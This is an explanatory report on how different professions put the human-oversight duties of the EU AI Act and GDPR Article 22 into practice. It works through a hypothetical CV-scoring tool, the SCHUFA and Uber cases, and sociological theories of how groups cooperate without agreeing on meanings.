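# How lawyers, engineers, risk officers and product teams put human oversight of AI into practice

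## What do rules on human oversight require, and of whom?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system and intervene in it to reduce its risks. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes oversight compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment and credit scoring. In an organisation that builds or buys such a system, at least four professions may have to act on this requirement. Lawyers define a duty and produce evidence that someone has met it, machine-learning engineers build a behaviour into the system, risk officers set up a control, and product teams design a screen.

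The Act's articles on oversight place duties on organisations, which decide who does the work. The articles don't mention lawyers, engineers, risk officers or product teams. EU data protection law also has provisions on automated decisions. A related demand, for "meaningful human control", came out of debates about weapons. It requires humans to keep enough control over a system to be responsible for what it does.

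### A tool that scores job applications

A hypothetical employer receives 10,000 job applications a month and buys a tool that scores each one. Its recruiters have a combined 360 hours a month to review the tool's output, which gives them 2.16 minutes per application if they review every one. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this kind of tool, CV-sorting software for recruitment, among the high-risk uses.

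The employer can't avoid the high-risk category by having a person sign off on the results. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, says that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a listed system stays high-risk however closely people are involved in its use. *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, from the law firm Hayes Solicitors, gives a similar example, in which a tool that ranks applications is still high-risk even though an HR manager approves the final hire.

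None of the high-risk duties binds the employer yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates. Rules for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those for recruitment and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI embedded in products that other EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery, apply from 2 August 2028. So anything a company did in 2026 about its high-risk oversight duties was preparation, and no regulator had yet enforced them.

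### What the provider owes

The Act divides the work between providers and deployers, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the invented case, the software vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

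However, an employer becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system or creates its own agent to sift CVs, as Data Protection Report points out. It then takes on the obligations the vendor would have had.

Most of the provider's oversight duties are in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, cited here from the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. Providers must design and develop high-risk systems, including suitable interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It is meant especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, on matters such as data quality, accuracy and robustness.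 The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, concludes in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a design fault and shouldn't go into production until it is fixed.

How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Our invented vendor might build a screen that shows the grounds for each score, and might also state in the instructions that a recruiter must read every application the tool would reject. In either case, the vendor identifies the measures. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble and reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's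 *AI Act Documents*, gives another example of a built-in measure, which is to subject the system, where appropriate, to operational constraints that it cannot override.

Paragraph 4 then lists what the people assigned to oversight must be in a position to do:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
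- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Some of these fit a recruitment tool better than others. A stop button has an obvious meaning on a machine with moving parts. But if the employer halts its recruitment tool in the middle of the month, only half the applicants will have scores, and it isn't clear that this is a safe state for anybody.

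Article 14 requires the system to reach the deployer in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do these five things. Because the verb is "enabled", the vendor must supply a tool with which a recruiter could catch a bad score, but the article doesn't oblige the recruiter to catch one. A vendor might conclude that a warning about over-reliance in the manual is enough. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) see a considerable risk of this and reject that reading. They argue that because the article also requires oversight to be effective, a vendor that never checks whether its measures work makes the requirement meaningless. The wording seems to support them, but a court can't confirm this until the duty applies.

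Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing, for instance, their faces with a reference database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception is large because police and border forces are among the most likely users. No other part of Article 14 sets a number of reviewers or ties review to each individual output.

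### What the deployer owes

A vendor can supply an override button but cannot control whether a recruiter's manager allows its use. Poland's public employment services had this problem between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

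Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. For the invented employer, competence might mean knowing the job it wants to fill, training might mean knowing the tool, and authority would mean being allowed to overrule a score. Support presumably includes time to read, but the article doesn't define the word.

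The same article surrounds this duty with others that generate a good deal of paper. Deployers must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it operates;
- suspend it, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines;
- keep the logs that the system generates, so far as they control them, normally for at least six months;
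- tell the people about whom the system makes or helps to make decisions, here the applicants, that they are subject to it.

An employer that uses such a system at the workplace must also inform the affected workers and their representatives beforehand. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil their monitoring duty under the Act if they comply with the internal governance rules of financial services law. Deployers remain free to decide how to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the provider's measures.

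That freedom shows in what organisations offer as proof. Teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). This is a practitioner's observation, not a survey finding. A chart gives names and reporting lines, but it doesn't show whether the people named have the training, authority to override the system or time that oversight requires.

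### In the loop, on the loop, and automation bias

Practitioners tend to describe oversight with two phrases that appear in neither article. A human *in* the loop approves the AI's output, while a human *on* the loop monitors the system and can step in. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg used the phrases this way at a research seminar in 2025.

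For the employer, the main difference is how long recruiters can spend on each file. With recruiters in the loop, they confirm every score before it counts and have only the 2.16 minutes for each file. With recruiters on the loop, scores take effect automatically while they watch the overall pattern, open files that look odd and stop the tool if something has gone wrong. They can then spend far longer on a single file, but no one reads most applications. Article 14 prescribes neither arrangement for recruitment. Lauber-Rönsberg reads the Act as requiring that oversight take place while the system is in use and that the overseer be able to intervene, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output. Beyond that, the Act specifies little about technical design.

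Both arrangements are vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A recruiter who sees a score of 31 out of 100 before opening the application may read it looking for reasons to agree. Psychologists knew of this bias from aviation long before current AI, but experiments are needed to establish whether it defeats oversight in practice. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they know of no earlier provision of EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

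Laux and Ruschemeier also find a mismatch between who has duties about automation bias under the Act and who controls its causes. In the psychological literature, those causes include tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty, whether people have to answer for their decisions, and how the interface presents information. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest. Yet Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, and Article 26 doesn't mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest interpreting the deployer's duty to ensure competence, training and support as including whatever it can do about the bias. This reading is plausible, which is all they claim for it, but awareness of the bias wouldn't increase the 2.16 minutes.

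A vendor worried about Article 14 could also cause the opposite error, by designing screens that make recruiters distrust the tool and overrule it too often. The extra mistakes would harm the employer and any applicants whom recruiters wrongly rejected despite a sound score.

### What the text leaves open

The Act sets "properly understand" as the standard for the overseer's knowledge but gives no test for meeting it. Depending on the system, it could be enough for a recruiter to know only that the tool scores career changers unreliably, or they might need to know how it weighs every field in the form. The EDPS checklist suggests mandatory training on the system's limits, exercises built on known failures, and periodic tests of how people decide without the system's help. But the EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves, and states that it is not a formal compliance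 tool.

Neither article specifies how many outputs a person must look at, except for biometric identification. Monitoring can cover every output or selected samples, and it can be constant or start only when an affected person asks for it. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate, and recommends a maximum workload per shift without giving a figure. For the invented employer, 10% means 1,000 applications a month and 21.6 minutes for each, which is enough for a careful reading. However, the EDPS means this rate for an audit of decision logs, so staff would read those applications only after the tool had processed them, and nobody would read the other 9,000.

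"Effective" is the hardest of the open terms to define. Johannes Walter, a researcher interviewed in Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, describes oversight at its most basic as the ability to intervene or overrule an algorithm's decision. The EDPS sets a much higher bar, defining effective oversight as having a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, though it disclaims any legal interpretation. A recruiter who has a working override button but no time to use it would meet Walter's minimum but not the EDPS's definition.

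Judging by outcomes requires knowing which outcomes were right, and people disagree about that in hiring. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from earlier work on fairness. A provider declares its tool fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's measure. The deployer may look at the same seven people and conclude that the process was fair. The provider's threshold doesn't bind the overseer, who has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics.

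Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, describe two ways an auditor might check compliance. The first is a checklist, with items such as a stop button, training for overseers and a warning to them about automation bias. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation can tick every item while its overseers catch no faulty outputs. The second is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set period and researchers measure how many faulty outputs they detect and correctly override. An experiment gives real evidence, but it requires money and trained researchers, its results may not apply to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it after an update or a change of staff. Langer, Lazar and Baum favour some combination, with experiments where a checklist leaves doubt. They warn that until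 there are concrete standards, virtually any implementation could pass as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible.

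## How can professions cooperate on a requirement they read differently?

Until there are concrete standards for "effective" oversight, the lawyer, engineer, risk officer and product team in the hypothetical employer's hiring project can each work from their own reading of the term, but they still have to deliver a single oversight arrangement together.

Professions may be able to cooperate on oversight without first agreeing on what it means. Sociologists and historians of science have documented people who cooperated for years without that kind of agreement, and have explained how with two ideas, the boundary object and the trading zone. Both ideas come mainly from studies of scientific work, so applying them to AI oversight in a company is an inference.

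### The museum in Berkeley

A boundary object is a thing or concept that several groups share and use differently but that is stable enough to coordinate their work. Star and Griesemer (1989) developed the idea in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, drawing on the early history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley.

The people who built the museum's collection wanted different things from it. Joseph Grinnell, its first director, wanted to develop a theory that changes in the environment drove natural selection, so he needed detailed records, comparable over decades, of which animals lived where and in what conditions. Annie Alexander, heir to a shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum and paid for it. She wanted to record Californian wildlife before it disappeared, and took little interest in the theory. Amateur collectors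 enjoyed the expeditions and hoped that taking part in serious science would make their conservation work more credible. Backwoods trappers mostly wanted money, and Alexander complained in a letter that they insisted on hitting animals over the head, which broke the skulls. University administrators judged the museum by the funding and prestige it brought in, and accepted it as long as Alexander paid.

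Star and Griesemer attribute the museum's success partly to standard methods. Grinnell told collectors exactly how to preserve an animal, label it and note the place, time and habitat of its capture. The label was essential to the science, and a zoologist told Star and Griesemer that without one "a specimen is just dead meat". Amateurs could follow Grinnell's instructions without knowing any evolutionary theory, because the instructions covered how to do the work but not why.

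Methods alone weren't enough, and the groups also came to rely on boundary objects. By Star and Griesemer's definition, these are flexible enough to adapt to each group's needs and robust enough to keep a common identity from one site to the next. They have a loose structure when groups use them together and a much tighter one when a single group uses them for its own work. Star and Griesemer found four kinds at the museum, and don't claim that the list is complete:

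- A repository is an ordered collection with a standard index, such as a library or the museum itself. People can take what they need from it without negotiating over their different purposes.
- An ideal type is a description that is vague enough to be useful in many places and exactly right in none. The concept of a species was one. It described no individual specimen, but both amateurs and theorists could use it.
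- Coincident boundaries give an object the same outline for everybody and different contents for each group. Collectors' maps of California showed campsites and trails, while biologists filled the same outline with shaded "life zones", an ecological concept.
- A standardised form gathers the same information from people in scattered places. Collectors filled one in when they obtained an animal.

The hiring project has candidates for all four. The tool's log of decisions could be a repository, where a lawyer looks for evidence and an engineer looks for errors. "Human oversight" resembles an ideal type, as does "meaningful human control", which a research programme at Delft has tried to define more precisely. Everyone may agree on the boundaries of "the recruitment tool", though the engineer thinks of a model and its data and the product team thinks of screens. The standardised form could be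 one on which recruiters explain why they changed a score.

The museum is a good case of cooperation without consensus, but Star and Griesemer acknowledge that the central archives and their own analysis favour the director and the patron. A trapper might have described more conflict. They also note that groups can settle conflicting concerns by coercing or silencing somebody. According to the summary in doc.surf's *boundary object*, the information scientist Isto Huvila is more sceptical, and uses archaeological reports to argue that creating a boundary object is always, to some degree, an expression of dominance. In a company, then, the form may favour whoever designed it.

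### More than a flexible word

The concept became popular, but many people who used it kept only interpretive flexibility, the idea that groups can read the same object differently. Star objected to this in *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010). The other two components in the original article were the way people's information and work needs shape the object, and a movement back and forth between a loosely structured version and more tailored ones. Star thought later authors had often mistaken the flexibility for the movement.

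By this standard, "human oversight" is a boundary object only if people need the shared version for their work, adapt it, and bring what they learn back to it. It isn't enough that lawyers and engineers read the term differently, because that is true of many vague words.

Suppose the loose version, written in the project plan, is that a recruiter reviews every application the tool would reject. The engineer tailors it by choosing the score below which an application counts as a rejection, and finds that 4,000 of the month's 10,000 applications fall below it. The product team calculates that 360 hours of recruiters' time allows 5.4 minutes for each of these, but trials suggest that a careful reading takes ten. If the team raises this with the group, and the group changes the threshold, the staffing or the promise, the plan is working as a boundary object in Star's full sense. If the engineer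 and the product team carry on separately without revisiting the plan, it is only wording that both accept.

Regulation can interfere with this movement. In a passage that Moore quotes, Star observes that administrators and regulatory agencies often try to control it and to make the loose and tailored versions equivalent. A checklist on which a working stop button counts as effective oversight would make the two equivalent, and nobody would then have occasion to notice that the button isn't enough.

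### Trading zones

The historian of physics Peter Galison faced a similar puzzle. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers in twentieth-century physics had their own journals and conferences, and they often disagreed about which entities existed and how to prove it. Yet they worked together all the time, although a then influential view of science implied that they should have talked past one another. Galison's explanation in *Trading Zone* (1999), also central to the book *Image and Logic* (1997), is that two groups can agree on rules of exchange while disagreeing about what the exchanged things mean, and even about what the exchange itself means. A trading zone is a setting where groups with different concepts work out a limited common language and use it to cooperate.

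Galison borrowed the idea from anthropology. In one Colombian valley, some peasants believed that a peso note hidden during a child's christening would receive the baptism. The owner would later spend the note while quietly calling its name three times, and expect it to return with other notes from the recipient's pocket. A landowner could still sell eggs to such a customer, because they agreed on the price even though they had incompatible ideas of money.

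Wartime radar is the example closest to an engineering project. According to Galison's *Trading with the Enemy* (2010), radio engineers needed physicists to produce effective microwave circuits, and the physicists needed the engineers' experience to design the apparatus. The engineers often replaced a complicated component with an "equivalent circuit", a simpler one that gave the same output for the same input. Julian Schwinger, a leading American theorist, produced such equivalents during the war and learned to ignore everything that didn't affect the relation between input and output. After the war he applied this approach, learned from a less prestigious group, to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, where he ignored details of particle collisions that made no difference to the final state.

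Galison uses terms from linguistics to describe the shared languages of trading zones. The simplest is a jargon of a few common words. A pidgin is a reduced language for a limited range of dealings, and a creole is rich enough for people to grow up in. Biochemistry has become a creole, because students can now train in it from the start. Many contact languages never become creoles. Some of the Korean-English pidgins of the 1950s vanished when the Korean War ended, and "neutronics", a field that nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to establish after 1945, more or less died out.

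People who speak a pidgin leave most of their own field out of the conversation. Physicists at CERN's Large Hadron Collider talked to engineers about the gas in the detectors and the failure rate of circuits, but not about the theory of the particles they were looking for. A hiring project might get by with a jargon of half a dozen terms, such as "override", "threshold" and "escalation", if everybody on the project used them in the same way. The lawyer wouldn't need to explain the case law behind "authority", and the engineer wouldn't need to explain how the model computes a score.

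This can work even among people in open conflict. Galison cites Boyd Fuller's research on disputes over water in the Florida Everglades, where regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farming interests had irreconcilable values, and some of their early meetings "exploded". They eventually negotiated over a limited set of recommendations for managing the water, without anyone having to give up their values. Galison adds that it would be very useful to know why this approach works in some disputes and not others, which suggests that in 2010 the theory couldn't predict which.

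Trading partners can be unequal. Physicists controlled the radar programme and had far more prestige than the engineers. Some linguists have argued that when unequal groups come into contact, the dominant group tends to supply the vocabulary and the subordinate group the grammar. Galison suspects that something similar happened with radar, with physicists supplying the terms and engineers the ways of calculating. If the pattern holds in companies, an oversight policy could be full of legal terms but follow the engineers' procedure, so its wording would be a poor guide to who had shaped it.

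### Cooperation by choice and by force

In 2007, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans and the psychologist Michael Gorman classified trading zones by whether the groups cooperate voluntarily or under coercion, and by whether they end up with separate cultures or a single one.

| | Cultures stay distinct | Cultures merge |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Fractionated: the groups share some objects or some language and otherwise keep to their own ways | Inter-language: the groups develop a new common language, as in biochemistry |
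| Coerced | Enforced: one group imposes its terms, and the others comply without adopting its way of thinking | Subversive: one group's way of thinking displaces the others' |

Galison's pidgins and creoles belong mainly to the inter-language type, which is only one of four types of trading zone. A zone of one type can also contain a zone of another, and a collaboration can change type over time.

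Oversight of AI looks like a nested case. The law compels the employer to arrange it, but the lawyer and the product team may cooperate willingly inside the company. It is also possible that the legal department imposes a form that engineers fill in without seeing its point, and then the zone is enforced. If the engineers later propose better questions and the lawyers accept them, the zone has become fractionated. The signed forms look much the same in both situations, so an outsider can't easily tell them apart from the paperwork alone.

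A fractionated zone can depend on a boundary object or on a person who speaks more than one profession's language. Collins and Evans call this skill interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with specialists in a field without being able to do their work. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) distinguishes it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work itself. Collins's best-known case concerns physicists who study gravitational waves. He proposed a test, modelled on the Turing test, of whether an outsider can learn enough of their talk to pass for one of them, provided that nobody asks for mathematics, calculations or work with equipment. Galison finds Collins's argument persuasive.

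In the hiring project, a compliance manager with interactional expertise could ask an engineer why the tool scores career changers badly and recognize an evasive answer, even without being able to train a model. That seems valuable, but the theory may be weakest in settings like this. According to a review in American Scientist of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, their scheme makes sense when one specialty is plainly the relevant one, but fits less well when many specialties and mediators are in contention. At least four professions have a claim on human oversight, so a manager fluent in machine learning may be no help when the product team and the risk officer disagree.

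### The disagreement nobody has noticed

All these accounts make disagreement look manageable, perhaps more manageable than it is. People who use the same word may assume they mean the same thing by it, and carry on until the difference does damage.

Steen, Timan and colleagues (2024) work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In *We need better images of AI and better conversations about AI*, they report seeing misunderstandings about "fairness" and "bias" in numerous AI projects. They write that data scientists, lawyers, moral philosophers, civil servants and citizens can each understand these words very differently. Their evidence is experience from their own projects, without counts or a comparison of cases, but it does come from observing people at work on AI.

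People in different professions can agree on a number, as they can on a word, without noticing that they read it differently. Steen and colleagues often hear that an algorithm is "98% accurate". For the employer's 10,000 monthly applications, that would mean 200 errors, but the percentage doesn't show whether the tool rejected 200 good applicants or let through 200 weak ones. A lawyer worried about discrimination and a manager worried about wasted interviews could both find the figure reassuring, for incompatible reasons.

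They propose giving the professions better boundary objects. One is a drawing of the system that includes the people and organisations around it and the feedback between them. The other is an extended version of the error matrix, the four-box table that sorts a system's outputs into correct and incorrect positives and negatives. They present both as thought experiments, so it is not yet known whether a team with such a drawing discovers more of its disagreements than a team without one.

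In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) use "counterfeit boundary object" for a term whose meaning changes between disciplines while each group believes that the others read it the same way. They argue that groups sharing a genuine boundary object know that their readings differ.

People describe AI agents in psychological terms such as "memory", "values", "trust" and "learning". A model does learn in training, in the sense that training changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. But people also assume that an agent in use is learning from its conversations, even though its weights are fixed. A manager who hears "learning" may then treat a year of good performance as a sign of maturing character, as it might be in a new employee, and give the agent more freedom than the evidence supports.

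Lasser-Chere and colleagues describe their work as conceptual analysis, which makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't measure how often it occurs or how much harm it does. Their opening example is Microsoft's description of its Bing chatbot in 2023 as becoming "confused" in long conversations, and they say they can't show that different words would have led to different engineering. On their account, the trouble comes from assumptions that a word brings from its home discipline, and "human oversight" isn't a psychological term. The more general danger, that each group assumes the others mean what it means, still applies to oversight.

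They also ask more of a boundary object than Star and Griesemer did. The 1989 definition doesn't require anybody to know that the readings differ. The museum did well even though only one side saw the difference clearly. When Alexander took offence at the university president's praise, which dwelt on money, Grinnell replied that the president and the regents valued the museum in dollars because they didn't know any better. Similarly, the egg seller in Colombia presumably didn't know about the baptised pesos.

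An unnoticed difference seems to do harm only when someone's work relies on it. The president didn't have to use the specimens. But if the employer's lawyer takes "reviewed by a recruiter" to mean that somebody read the application, while the product team means that somebody clicked "confirm", the lawyer will certify, in good faith, something that didn't happen.

### Three questions to ask of any case

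The two theories and the objection to them suggest three questions about professions that share a requirement:

1. Do the groups know that they differ?
2. Does a shared artefact carry work between them?
3. Can one group correct another's version?

No one has validated these questions as a measure, and a "no" to one of them doesn't prove that cooperation has failed.

Groups that know they differ can decide which differences matter. The lawyer and the product team don't need the same theory of oversight, but they do need to discover that they mean different things by "reviewed". If they find they have no workable common meaning, they may need what researchers call boundary negotiating artifacts, which are documents or models that people use to work out a shared meaning.

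An artefact helps professions cooperate if someone in another profession needs its contents to do their own job. Grinnell couldn't study the distribution of a species without the collectors' notes. A decision log meets this test if the risk officer uses it to calculate the override rate (the share of reviewed outputs that recruiters change or reject) and the engineer uses the same entries to find faults in the model. An oversight policy fails the test if no department consults it, even if every department has signed it and many professions helped to write it.

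Correction is the most demanding of the three. Galison gives an example from around 1990, when mathematicians and string theorists each calculated the number of curves of a certain kind in a geometrical problem. The mathematicians got 2,682,549,425 and the string theorists got 317,206,375. Neither group could follow the other's methods, but both could see that the two numbers were incompatible. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program, and their corrected result matched the string theorists'. The dispute started a trading zone between the two fields, which led to joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes.

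The professions that oversee AI need to make claims that can be checked against each other. An engineer's log can't contradict a lawyer's file that contains only training certificates and an organisational chart. But if the file claims that recruiters catch faulty scores, the engineer could disprove it with an experiment of the kind that Langer, Lazar and Baum describe. The lawyer would then have to change the claim or ask for a change in the oversight arrangement, provided that the result reaches the lawyer and the company accepts it as evidence.

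The parts of the test need different evidence. A document can show that a shared form or log exists, but it takes interviews or observation to find out whether people know they disagree, or whether a risk officer has ever made an engineer change a threshold.

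## How do lawyers turn human oversight into duties and evidence?

Lawyers contribute to oversight mostly through documents, such as opinions on which rules apply, contracts and files of evidence. Guidance from regulators and law firms implies that a lawyer should first classify the system, then work out which organisation bears each duty, interpret the standard, allocate the work through contracts and instructions for use, and finally make sure that somebody keeps proof. Actual practice may be less orderly.

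The hypothetical employer's lawyer has to classify the recruitment tool under two laws. The AI Act classes the tool as high-risk because of its purpose, whether or not a recruiter takes part. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, the recruiter's role can determine whether the rules on automated decisions apply. The GDPR is also more urgent because regulators already enforce it.

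### Human involvement as a threshold

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice split this into three conditions, all of which must hold: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has effects of that kind. A job rejection easily meets the third condition, and the GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. Disputes in recruitment are therefore usually about whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

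If all three conditions hold, the employer may take the decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on contract or consent must also let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a person takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, but the rest of the GDPR still does.

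The legal effect of human involvement depends on when it happens. A recruiter who properly reviews an application before the rejection can take the decision outside Article 22. If the recruiter reviews it only after the rejected applicant complains, that review is a safeguard, and the original rejection was still automated.

This gives organisations a reason to put a person somewhere in the process and call the tool "decision support". The UK has a similar threshold, and its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers using automated recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions. *Algorithms in the hiring room*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports that most of them believed their tools only supported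 decisions. The employers had volunteered and the ICO didn't audit them, so the finding doesn't show how common the problem is among employers in general. If anything, it understates the problem, because employers with the weakest arrangements had the least reason to volunteer.

### A credit score that was itself a decision

In the Court of Justice case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information to its clients, who made the decisions.

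A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision. The CJEU held that it was if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned in part that a narrower reading would allow evasion. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

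Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first interpretation of Article 22. Boardman concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, as well as the lender, has a duty to comply.

The Wiesbaden court's question treated SCHUFA and the lender as separate "controllers", the GDPR's term for organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. A vendor that scores job applications only on the employer's instructions differs from SCHUFA because it would not normally be a controller. The employer would then answer for both the score and the rejection.

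The judgment leaves open how thorough a human review must be. The judges treated the score itself as the decision, so they didn't have to rule on what a bank clerk or recruiter must do with a file. A score that determines almost every outcome is clearly decisive, but a lawyer can't tell from the judgment whether one that determines 80% of outcomes would be.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated in the investigation and describes the case in *Automated decisions* (2026). The case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated some accounts on suspicion of fraud and deactivated others, temporarily or permanently, because of low customer ratings.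 Drivers earned nothing from the platform while their accounts were deactivated. The Dutch authority found that no human had intervened in these decisions.

Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Uber is appealing and that the company says people now take part in such decisions. The authority also found that Uber had committed a separate breach by failing to tell drivers that the decisions about them were automated. An employer that wrongly classifies its tool as decision support risks both breaches, since it will probably not give applicants the information required for Article 22 decisions.

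Uber's case was easy because the regulator found that no human was involved. Drivers had already taken the harder question of token involvement to the Dutch courts. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that Uber's staff had taken part in deactivating several drivers for suspected fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in 2023, finding that the staff's part had been little more than symbolic.

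### What makes involvement "meaningful"

UK statutes now distinguish between real and token human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with provisions under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The parallel provision for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), has had the same wording in full force since 5 February 2026. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, as in a candidate score.

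The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a piece of draft guidance on automated decision-making, proposes criteria. The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
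- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects this human involvement in every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because nobody is involved in the decisions left unchecked. Designing the system doesn't count either, because that happened long before anyone applied for the job. The organisation should also record how a human was involved. The EDPS's example, an audit of 10% of the decision log, would not meet these criteria.

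These criteria are not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to the ICO (2026), and the guidance will also inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The UK has also relaxed the rules for decisions that fail the test. The ICO describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. A British employer can therefore automate rejections more freely than an EU employer, provided that it offers the safeguards and doesn't rely on sensitive data such as health records, which is still more tightly restricted.

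The EU has considered loosening Article 22. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, which is separate from the amending regulation that postponed the AI Act's duties, sought to clarify that an organisation can use the article's exceptions even when a person could have made the decision. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among the member states seemed to drop the change (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed their position on the GDPR amendments on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and three-way negotiations come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until those end in a new law, the employer's lawyer has to work with Article 22 as the Court of Justice interpreted it.

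### Why Article 14 needs a different reading

Article 14 of the AI Act grew partly out of the same concern. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace it through the EU's earlier policy papers, including an expert group's report that referred to the right in Article 22. But the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI described oversight more broadly. People could approve each output before it takes effect, revise it afterwards, monitor the system and switch it off if necessary, or design it to hand decisions to a human at set limits. Of these, only approval beforehand closely resembles the human involvement that takes a decision outside Article 22.

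| | Article 22 GDPR | Article 14 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The controller | The provider, with related duties for the deployer in Article 26 |
| When people matter | Before each decision takes effect | While the system is in use, with measures planned at the design stage |
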